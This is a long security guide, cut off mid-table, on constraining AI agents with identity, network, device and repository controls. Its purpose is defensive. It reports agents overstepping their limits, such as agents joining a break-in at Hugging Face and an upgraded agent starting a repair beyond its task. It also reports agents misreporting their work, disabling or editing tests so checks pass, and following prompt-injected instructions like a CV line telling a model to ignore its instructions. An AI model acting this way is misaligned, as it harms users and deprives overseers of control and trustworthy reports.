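# Constraining AI agents with identity, network and software controls

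## AI agents, harnesses and the points where they can be stopped

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. Its output has effects outside the conversation once a program around it can turn some of that text into file edits, system commands or calls to a business application. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, six cyber security agencies from five countries describe such systems as made up of agents that rely on language models to reason, plan, decide and act autonomously.

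A harness is the program around an AI model. It gives the model instructions, context and tools, and runs the actions the model chooses. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its Claude models, and Codex does the same job for OpenAI's models. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), reports that mid-tier models in a capable harness can achieve results comparable to those of top-tier models. A security team that reviews only which models its staff may use therefore overlooks the harness, which runs the agent's actions and determines much of what it can do. An approved harness is one that the organisation has reviewed, configured and permitted.

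### The path of one action

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser (code that reads structured input) and open a draft pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the harness does with such a request.

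The developer's request is a small part of the prompt that Codex assembles for the model. It comes last, after general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the current permissions, any standing instructions from the user or project, and the current folder. Codex sends the prompt over the network to the service that runs the model. The address of that service is a setting, so a user can point the harness at a different provider.

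The service returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text. In Bolin's example, the request contains the tool name `shell`, the command `cat README.md`, which displays a file, and the folder to run it in. At this point the model has only proposed the command and has no means of running it.

The harness performs the action by having the operating system start a process. It then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request. To fix the parser bug, the agent reads files, edits them and runs the tests. Near the end, one command sends the new code across the network to the service that hosts the repository, the project's shared store of code. That service checks the credential (the key or token that proves who is calling) and accepts or rejects the change.

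A control point is a place where a person or mechanism can see, allow, change or refuse an agent's action. This path has at least six.

| Step | What can observe it | What can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the harness a task | Sign-in records; the harness's transcript | Company sign-in, before the session starts |
| The harness queries the model | Network proxy; the model provider's logs | Network rules on which model services staff may reach |
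| The model proposes a tool call | The harness | A permission rule; a hook, which is a program the harness runs at a fixed moment; the user |
| The operating system runs the command | Monitoring software on the device | File permissions; a sandbox, which limits files, processes and network access |
| A request leaves the machine | Firewall, proxy or gateway | The same equipment, by destination or by tool |
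| The affected system receives the request | That system's own log | Its access rules, spending limits or approval steps |

Each control point has access to different information, so one can rarely replace another. The harness has the task and the proposed command, but it cannot determine what the command will do when it runs. For example, a harmless-looking command to run the tests executes whatever code the test files contain. The operating system handles every file that code opens, but it has no record of what the developer wanted. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system enforces the payment threshold and the repository blocks the unsafe merge.

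Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the edit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that these copies do not cover changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems. Unwanted changes to those systems therefore have to be refused before they are made.

Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, which for a coding agent is the harness, and servers that each offer some capability, such as searching files or querying a database. A server can be a process on the same laptop or a service on the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only what it needs, and is responsible for consent and security policy.

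The standard cannot make the host meet that responsibility. Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification's November 2025 edition, states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level and leaves access controls to whoever builds the software. A team that knows an integration "uses MCP" therefore knows how the parts connect, but not what limits them. The July 2026 edition made it easier to control calls at a company gateway. Requests to servers over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, must now name the tool in a header, a labelled field in front of the message. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the gateway can then authorise a call without unpacking the message. It cannot check calls to a server that runs as a local process on the laptop, because those calls do not pass through it.

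### Enforced and advisory controls

An enforced control limits what an agent can do regardless of what the model outputs, while an advisory control only influences that output. For example, the instruction "Do not merge your own changes" in a prompt is advisory, but a repository rule that rejects merges from the agent's account is enforced.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, explains why the difference matters. Even a well-behaved model can execute a dangerous action if nothing around it constrains what it can do, and an attacker who has taken control of the model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action. Advisory controls are still useful because they reduce the number of bad attempts, and a second model that reviews proposed actions can catch ambiguities that no rule covers. OpenAI says they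 must never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

Some controls fall between prompt instructions and enforced limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. A prompt instruction cannot block an action, but the classifier's decisions still depend on a model's judgement, so a team that has to guarantee a limit should not count it as enforced.

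### Why a harness does not provide isolation

A harness is an ordinary program. On a laptop, it normally runs under the employee's account, and the commands it starts inherit that account's rights. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can run any command the user could. OpenAI warns that a harness does not guarantee isolation, which comes from the execution environment and the controls around it.

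Harnesses come with sandboxes, but a sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools, so a team that turns one on still needs to check which tools run inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own guardrails. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code likewise describes sandboxing as isolation for only the tool that runs shell commands, and as a separate layer from the permission rules.

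The harness can have flaws of its own. Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code, both since patched. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Before the user answered, one flaw allowed the project's code to run, and the other allowed a malicious project to extract data, including the user's Anthropic access keys. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

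Computer security has had a test for this kind of mechanism since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the check could get around it. The system must invoke it every time, because any program that skips it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it meets the first two requirements.

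Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell machine of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it fell short of a reference monitor because programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

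A harness on a laptop fails in much the same way. Unless administrators lock its settings, the employee can change them, and so can any command running with the employee's rights. The harness checks a command when the model proposes it, but does not check each action the command then takes. It is also large and changes often. Modern operating systems fail the size requirement too, so in practice teams settle for mechanisms that the agent cannot alter or bypass. That is a reason to put the limits that must hold in the operating system, the network or the affected system, and to use the harness for what it does best, judging proposed actions in the context of the task.

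### Where the harness runs

Who can set those limits depends on where the harness runs. OpenAI's guide distinguishes local, remote and hybrid arrangements. A company can host a remote harness itself and keep control of the machines. The table shows the case where a provider hosts it.

| Arrangement | The organisation controls | The provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Harness on an employee's laptop | The device, its network, the harness settings and the credentials | The model service, and the data that reaches it |
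| Harness hosted by a provider | Who may start an agent, which data and applications it may use, and when it needs approval | The harness, the machines, the separation between customers, and any credentials it stores |
| Hybrid: provider's harness, company's connectors | The connectors and gateways inside its own network, and the systems behind them | The harness and the model service |

Running the harness on an employee's laptop leaves the organisation with nearly every control point, but it also puts the agent on the same machine as everything else the employee keeps there. Prompts, file contents and tool results may all still leave the premises for the model provider. With a hosted harness, commands run in someone else's data centre, which the organisation's device monitoring does not cover, so the team depends on whatever evidence the provider supplies. The organisation's own business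 systems can still refuse requests.

OpenAI points out that customers remain responsible for the connectors they manage, even when a remote agent initiates the request. With hybrids, it is easy to miss this and assume that the provider looks after the whole chain.

The user's screen doesn't reliably show where an agent is running. A Claude Code session on a phone may be running on Anthropic's infrastructure, on infrastructure the employer operates, or on the employee's own laptop with the phone as a remote control. Each location has a different set of controls, so an inventory of agents has to record which set applies.

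### What the controls have to cover

Most companies already manage credentials for people and conventional software. OpenAI uses invoice processing to show why an agent with the same credential needs additional controls. In its example, the credential holder is handling invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing it means a new contract and refers the decision to a manager. Conventional software stops because it has no rule for renewals. An agent may infer that invoice processing depends on the subscription, and pay. The credential gives the agent access to the payment system without specifying which payments belong to the task, so if the vendor and amount are within limits, the payment passes every technical check even though nobody authorised the company to sign a contract.

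An agent can cause harm because it is mistaken, because an attacker has manipulated it, or because it pursues its task further than anyone intended. An enforced limit works the same way in all three cases, but advisory defences do not. For example, a filter that looks for hostile text does nothing about the agent's own mistakes.

Mistakes are the most ordinary case. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, told ITPro in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that agents sometimes delete data, change a configuration or bypass a control, and sometimes then report that the task went fine. He advises companies to put guardrails in the connected systems as well as in the instructions, and never to treat the agent's account of its work as the record. Instructions can also get lost in long sessions. When a conversation outgrows the amount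 of text the model can take in, Claude Code replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may drop out, so a warning about the production database in the first message could be lost.

Manipulation works mainly through prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if the user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. He compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers learned to prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. The same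 fix doesn't work for a language model, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. Training the model and marking which passages are data make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

He concludes that designers should assume the model can be fooled and plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. In the parser example, a file in the repository might contain instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI's answer is a repository policy that blocks both changes and a credential that lets the agent propose code but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage does not reach production.

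An agent can exceed its scope without an attacker's involvement, even while doing its task well. In August 2026, ASD (2026) highlighted an Australian case, first reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Rashidi's survey cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. The survey found no access-control paper in its collection that addressed the problem.

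The most serious public example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 agents took part, and that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Clearer task instructions would be a weak defence against agents that already know they are acting outside their task.

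## Mapping existing security controls onto an agent

Most companies already have security controls on accounts, laptops, networks, applications and data. Each of these areas is a control domain, with its own controls and often its own team. In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued joint guidance on agentic AI. The Australian edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because an agent is still software that runs on machines and communicates over networks. Existing controls do apply to agents, but unevenly, so a team needs a way to find the gaps.

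### Domains and checkpoints

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) offers a convenient list of domains. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Zero trust is the principle that no user, device or program earns access merely by being inside the company network. The model has five pillars:

- Identity covers the accounts of people and of programs.
- Devices covers anything that can connect to a network, including virtual machines.
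- Networks covers the channels that carry messages, internal and external.
- Applications and workloads covers programs and services, wherever they run.
- Data covers files and fragments of files, including backups.

Three further capabilities cut across all five: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance.

CISA grades each pillar from "traditional" to "optimal". Under traditional access management, an account keeps its access permanently, subject to periodic review. Under optimal management, the company grants access only when someone needs it and only for the action at hand. An agent that works through a traditional account gets all the access the employee has accumulated over the years. CISA's model makes no recommendations on incorporating AI, so the team has to work out how to apply each pillar to an agent.

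*Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the checks work. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. The request comes from a subject, which is a combination of user, application and device. NIST counts programs as subjects, so an agent fits the scheme without changes.

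NIST compares the arrangement to an airport, where staff screen passengers at a checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it counts as trusted. An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own position in the traffic, so NIST recommends making the trusted area as small as possible. An agent on a developer's laptop usually starts inside the trusted area, because it acts within a session for which the developer has already signed in and passed the account and device checks.

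NIST is also preparing a ready-made set of controls for agents, but had not published it by late October 2026, so for now a team has to do the analysis itself. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance derived by tailoring a general baseline. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases. ("Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) The page's only documents are a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026.

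### Building the grid

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the agent's task and the particular effects that must not happen.
2. For each domain, list the controls already in force on the accounts, machines and systems the agent will use.
3. For each control, ask what it can observe of the agent, what it can stop, who can change it and where it is blind.
4. For each unwanted effect, mark the controls that would stop it before it completes.
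5. Attempt the effect in a test, and correct the grid where the result differs.

Teams tend not to ask who can change a control. If the agent's account can edit a setting, that setting only guides the agent rather than constraining it. Teams should also consider which people can make changes, because NIST warns that any administrator with access to the rules behind access decisions can make unapproved changes or disruptive mistakes.

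A control can't stop an action it can't detect, and an investigator may later take the empty log as proof that nothing happened.

### The parser bug, domain by domain

In OpenAI's parser example, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency (third-party code that a project relies on) and disable a security test.

To fill in the grid, suppose the harness runs on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account, and the company keeps a private registry of packages it has reviewed. The planted text is a setup note that says contributors must install a certain package from the public registry and switch off an "unreliable" test that feeds the parser malformed files. Assume also that the model tries to follow the note.

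| Domain | Can observe | Can stop | Who can change it | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign-ins, and each use of a credential | Merging, if the agent's credential only allows proposals | Identity administrators | Work on local files; which of the two acted, if the agent borrows the developer's credential |
| Devices | The install command, the processes it starts, the files they touch | Unapproved programs; access outside permitted folders | Device administrators, and the developer if they have administrator rights | Whether the task needed the package; what an edit to a test file means |
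| Networks | The destination, time and size of the download | Connections to the public registry | Network administrators | The contents of encrypted traffic; packages already on the laptop |
| Applications: the harness | The task, the setup note and each proposed command | The install command, by a rule or hook | Administrators, if they have locked the settings; otherwise the developer and any command the agent runs | What a permitted command does once it has started |
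| Applications: repository and build system | Every changed file in the pull request | The merge, until checks pass and a colleague approves | Repository administrators, and anyone who may edit the files that define the checks | Everything that happened on the laptop |
| Data | Access to labelled files, and transfers of them | Reading or uploading protected files | Data owners and the security team | Unlabelled secrets, such as a key in a settings file |

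CISA would put the harness and the repository in the same pillar, but they need separate rows because the harness has the context of the task, while the change takes effect in the repository.

The two planted instructions lead to very different results. Many package managers run a package's code while installing it, so the unapproved package can act immediately on the laptop with the developer's rights. The controls that can respond in time are on the device, in the network and in the harness, with the data controls as a backstop if the package tries to access labelled files. A repository rule against unknown dependencies applies too late to protect the laptop. It may never apply, because an agent can install a package without adding it to the project's list of dependencies, which leaves no trace in the pull request. OpenAI's repository policy protects production, but a team that relies on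 the repository alone leaves the laptop exposed.

If an agent disables a test, the change harms nobody until it is merged. Almost every other control allows the change, because the agent is editing a file in a folder it is supposed to edit and uploading it to a permitted destination with a valid credential. Only controls in the repository, and perhaps a check in the harness, can detect the disabled test.

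A required test in the repository may not stop the agent if the build system runs whatever version is in the branch, because the agent can edit the test so that it passes. The company has to keep the test where the agent can't change it, or set the repository to require the security team's approval for any change to it.

Neither outcome requires an attacker. Amazon Web Services' *Balancing speed and safety* (2026), a framework for coding agents, notes that an agent fixing a bug may disable an unreliable test without being told to. Agents also invent package names and can then install a package that a stranger has published under one of them. The controls in the same rows of the grid catch these mistakes.

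Identity controls still let someone with valid credentials reach whatever the account permits, as NIST accepts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority tricked it.

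The grid can also be used to test other checklists quickly. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents with agents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that, under these practices, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices list monitoring of the model, harness, host and network but omit identity. The omission matters to a company whose agents run at a provider, because the evidence it holds itself is of how credentials were used in its own systems.

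### Reach, blast radius and the maximum completed effect

A grid describes controls, but a team also needs to compare deployments, and OpenAI proposes three measures for this. The reachable surface, or reach, is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before an independent person or system must make another decision.

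OpenAI considers an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent has broad reach because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot send one on its own. But it can still read the records, and the data may leave by another permitted route. A team that looked only at the approval step would overestimate the agent's safety.

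For the parser bug, the measures depend far more on the setup than on the task. The table compares the agent on an open laptop with the same agent in a restricted environment.

| Measure | Developer's account, open internet | Sandbox, private registry, credential for proposals only |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every file, key and internal system the developer can use; any internet address | The project folder, the test tools, the registry and the repository |
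| Effective blast radius | Stolen keys and whatever they open; altered code, if the developer may merge alone | A damaged working copy; a draft that misleads its reviewer |
| Maximum completed effect | A package copies keys to a stranger's server | A draft pull request |

Reducing reach is usually the better first step, because a company can reverse a bad merge but can't make a leaked key secret again, and replacing every exposed key takes time. OpenAI likewise suggests listing which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards.

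### Four questions, and an agent that outgrew the answers

Anthropic's security team uses a shorter screening test. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, sets it out. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, asks four things about every proposed agent:

- What untrusted content does it take in? Untrusted means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter.
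- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- What is the blast radius if it goes wrong, judged by scope and severity?
- What can the security team observe, and can it tell the agent's actions from the user's?

The answers lead to a principle he calls least agency: grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

Clinton's main example is an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to incidents. An on-call engineer has to open a Slack channel, bring in the right people and keep notes while looking for the fault. The agent took over much of that work. It had three tools: read-only access to production logs, access to Slack, and the ability to draft a document for the post-incident review.

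The team judged that the agent took in no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack were internal. The agent could create documents and post Slack messages, but it could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. Every action was recorded in the SIEM, the central system where a security team collects and searches logs, so the team expected to notice anything odd within minutes.

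The answer "none" for untrusted content looks optimistic, because internal logs often contain text from outside. A web server, for example, typically records the address each visitor requests and the browser name the visitor's software supplies, and an attacker can write instructions into either. Clinton says the logs held no personal data, but they could still have held untrusted text. By his own definition, "none" is correct only if no outsider can influence what the logs contain.

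In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and kept everything else the same, including its tools, permissions and prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace, the record a program leaves of where it failed. The agent had finished its assigned work and the human responder had not arrived, so it used Slack to ask another agent, which had permission to write code, for a fix. The other agent submitted the fix as a pull request, which a person reviewed before it went to production.

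The original assessment had treated posting to Slack as a minor form of write access, which it was while only people acted on the messages. Once a coding agent also took requests through Slack, permission to post there gave indirect access to the code. The new model was the first to use this route, but the permissions had already allowed it. To measure an agent's reach, a team therefore has to trace its messages to every agent or automated process that acts on them.

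The largest possible effect was still a proposed change, because humans reviewed the code. Clinton says the worst case was a code change containing a line from the production logs. He concludes that limits should apply to access and actions, and shouldn't depend on beliefs about what today's model can do. Anthropic has since made such exchanges between agents a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring them.

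The episode also weakens Clinton's rule that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, its agent-specific risk is close to zero and the team should move quickly. By his account, this agent took in none and still went beyond its task. His question about content assesses exposure to attackers, so teams still need to ask the other three questions about an agent with trustworthy inputs. They should also ask all four again after a model upgrade, even if the configuration file is unchanged.

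### Controls near the effect, tools in combination

The advice to place a control close to the effect it limits follows from NIST's airport analogy. Nothing is checked after the last checkpoint, so each additional step between the check and the effect gives the agent another way around the check. For example, if a harness rule refuses the merge command, the agent could still merge through a script, a browser or another agent. A rule in the repository covers all of these routes because every merge happens there.

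The closer a control is to an action's effect, the less information it has about the action's purpose. The repository can detect that a test file has changed, but it has no record that the developer asked only for a parser fix. Some control therefore has to compare the action with the task, usually in the harness or in a review. OpenAI describes several layers: guidance to the model, a check of each proposed action against the task, limits at the affected system, limits on execution and network access, and detection. It says that no single layer can determine that an action is safe.

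A control's timing matters as well as its position. The Five Eyes guidance describes a support agent that receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that first decision. When an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because nothing checks the individual calls. In the grid, a one-time access check belongs under "can stop" only for the moment it runs.

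Reviewing tools one at a time misses the risks that come from using them together. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent with one tool that reads sensitive data and another that sends messages externally can disclose the data. In the other, an agent with a shell, which runs system commands, can bypass higher-level controls if network access is unrestricted.

Ten tools make 45 pairs and an even larger number of longer chains, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. It is easier to group the tools by what they do (taking in untrusted text, reading sensitive data, running code or changing records, and sending data out) and test every path from untrusted text to a serious effect.

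In the parser case, reading the repository, installing packages and contacting the internet are each routine for a developer. Together they let a stranger use text in the repository to send the developer's keys to an outside server. A team can test that path safely by planting a note in a practice repository that tells the agent to install a harmless package, which contacts a server the company owns. If the server receives the contact, the path is open. The team should check the server and the network log, since the agent's summary may be wrong. If the model ignores the note, the boundary hasn't been tested, so the team should also run the install command directly.

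The results go out of date. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and advises keeping new actions disabled until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

Stopping some attacks requires several controls working together. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* covers design tenets that NIST released in October 2026. According to the article, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of explicit delegation, minimal privileges, a separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

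### Layers that fail together

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), concludes that no single safeguard is reliable under worst-case inputs and that defence in depth is therefore mandatory. An extra layer adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If two of them always fail together and the third fails independently, the two count as one layer, and the share rises to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100.

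| How the layers fail | Share that gets through | Out of 2,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| One layer misses half of what another missed; the third is independent | 1 in 200 | 10 |
| Two always fail together | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| All three always fail together | 1 in 10 | 200 |

Agents make the difference larger because an agent that meets a refusal may try something else. If it makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. At 1 in 100 per attempt, it is about 63%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, and an attacker who learns which wording gets through will reuse it.

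Miss rates of this kind suit detectors and reviewers, human or automated, but fit fixed rules less well. A network rule that blocks the public registry blocks it every time, but does nothing about a malicious package on the approved list. For such a rule, it is more useful to ask which actions fall outside its scope and whether another layer covers them.

Layers can share a weakness. AWS warns that two sessions of the same model, one writing code and the other reviewing it, can have the same blind spots, and recommends a different model for the review where practical. In the parser case, a reviewing model that also reads the planted note may accept that the test is unreliable. Another vendor's model is less likely to accept this, but it could still be misled because it reads the same text. A lock on the test in the repository would fail for other reasons, such as an administrator's mistake.

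Controls can also fail together when they share an administrator. If the developer's account can change both the harness settings and the laptop's security software, one hostile command could disable both. When two rows have the same answer in the "who can change it" column, the team should not count those controls as independent. Monitoring dashboards are not independent either if they all draw on records the agent wrote. The Five Eyes guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs.

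Human review works as a separate layer only when reviewers have time to think. AWS warns that when every change goes to a person, reviewers approve them by reflex, and it suggests reserving human review for decisions that need judgement.

### Restricting agents to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a low-value process. They advise this caution because security practices, evaluation methods and standards have yet to mature. Until they do, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

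Clinton, of Anthropic, warns that when a security team refuses to approve agents, employees connect them anyway, and the team has no records of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He gives no figures on how often this happens. OpenAI makes a similar point about controls that get in the way of legitimate work. Both companies sell agents, which doesn't make the warning wrong but is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere. Clinton is equally clear that approving agents without controls produces incidents.

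The two positions are closer in practice than they seem, because the risk of a task depends on how the company deploys the agent. Fixing a parser bug is plausibly low-risk in the restricted environment above, but not on a laptop that holds production keys. Both sides also recommend starting small. The agencies call for deploying agents in phases and gradually increasing their access, and Anthropic enables an agent for a small group, monitors the records and then expands.

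Clinton's account and the agencies' guidance differ on Anthropic's incident-response agent. The agent read production logs during security incidents, which is hard to describe as non-sensitive work. The agencies also call for mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk activity by itself. The upgraded agent did this when it went from documenting an incident to starting a repair. Clinton presents the outcome as a success for the controls because a person reviewed the fix. Under the agencies' advice, it would count as a failure to confine the agent to its task, even though no harm followed.

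Clinton suggests handling a request by looking for conditions under which the team would approve it. This works when an enforced control can limit the agent to effects the company can reverse. For example, the developer can have an agent that proposes parser fixes if it runs in the restricted environment. When no available control can do that, as with an agent that needs standing authority to delete production records, the agencies' refusal is the better answer. The team can still offer a version that reads and drafts but leaves the deletion to a person, so the employee has an approved tool in the meantime.

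## Choosing the identities and credentials an agent uses

A repository can block an agent's merges while accepting the developer's only if the two sign in separately. If the agent uses the developer's credential, both have the same rights. A company therefore has to decide which identity an agent uses before it can write most of its access rules. This decision also determines whose name appears in the logs.

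### The identities in one task

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what the requester may do. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug, the task involves five identities.

| Identity | In the parser example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The developer, through company sign-on | Someone with the developer's account started the work | Whether the developer wanted a particular action |
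| Harness client | The company's registered copy of the harness | Which application is asking for access | Which machine is running it |
| Running workload | The process or virtual machine that runs the harness | A known program in a known environment is calling | Whose request it is serving |
| Task or session | "Fix the parser bug", opened at 10:00 | Which request an action belongs to | Whether the action helps with that request |
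| Target system | The repository service | The agent has reached the real repository | Whether the repository's contents are safe to read |

OpenAI likewise treats an agent's identity as a combination of facets. Its list also includes a bill of materials, which documents the software behind the agent and gives evidence of where that software came from.

The workload identity, which belongs to a running program rather than a person, is probably the least familiar of the five. SPIFFE is a widely deployed framework for issuing such identities. Its provisioning service gathers evidence about the program and its environment, checks it against company policy, and issues a short-lived credential if the program passes. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at six companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, applies this model to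 agents. It gives each agent exactly one workload identifier and a credential tied to a cryptographic key. The agent can then prove that it holds the key without sending it.

A static API key is a fixed string that a program sends with every request, so it works for anyone who copies it and doesn't identify the sender. The draft calls static keys an antipattern for agent identity.

The target system needs an identity too, because an agent that connects to an impostor hands over its data and its token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services. In mutual TLS, each end of a connection presents a certificate.

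### How a person delegates a task

OAuth is the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorisation server, normally part of the company's sign-on system, issues tokens that other systems accept. The sequence below combines the OAuth steps in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues with the task token that OpenAI describes.

1. The developer signs in to the authorisation server in a browser, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access the agent has requested.
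2. The server sends the harness a code. The harness redeems it and authenticates with the agent's own credential, so the server now has separate evidence of the person and the agent.
3. The server issues a task token, tied to the developer and to the running workload, that sets out the permitted purpose and scope.
4. The harness exchanges the task token for a narrower, short-lived one that covers a particular system and action. The server can refuse at this point, before the agent holds anything the repository would accept.
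5. The harness presents the narrow token to the repository, which checks it and decides.

Many access tokens are signed pieces of text with named fields. For the parser bug, the narrow token might contain these:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `company-login` | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `developer-4127` | The person who delegated the work |
| `client_id` | `coding-agent` | The agent doing the work |
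| `aud` | `code-repository` | The only system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `parser:read parser:propose` | Read the parser project and propose changes to it |
| `task_id` | `parser-bug-881` | The request this work belongs to |
| `exp` | 11:00 | When the token stops working |

The company would have to add `task_id` itself, and a real token gives the expiry time as a number. The repository verifies the signature, expiry time and intended recipient, then looks up what the developer and the agent may each do. If the agent tries to merge its fix, the repository rejects the request, even if the developer may merge, because the token's scope covers only proposing changes. If the agent sends the same token to the payment system, that system rejects it because `aud` names the repository.

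Sometimes a tool has to call another service to finish the job. Kasselman and colleagues warn against having the tool forward the token it received. An attacker who found that token in a log or crash dump could use it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger amount. The tool should instead exchange the token for one meant for the next service. Within one system, a transaction token can fix details such as the amount, so that nobody can reuse the token with different details.

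The sequence depends on someone having translated "fix the parser bug" into the permission `parser:propose`, a step the draft leaves out of scope. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. If the model chooses its own permissions, text planted in the repository can influence its choice. For routine work, a company can avoid this by setting maximum permissions for each kind of task, such as read and propose on one repository for a bug fix, and having the authorisation server refuse anything beyond them.

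### Borrowed, separate or delegated access

A company can let the agent use an employee's credential, give it a service account (an account that belongs to a program), or have the employee delegate authority to it through tokens like the one above.

| | Employee's credential | Service account | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
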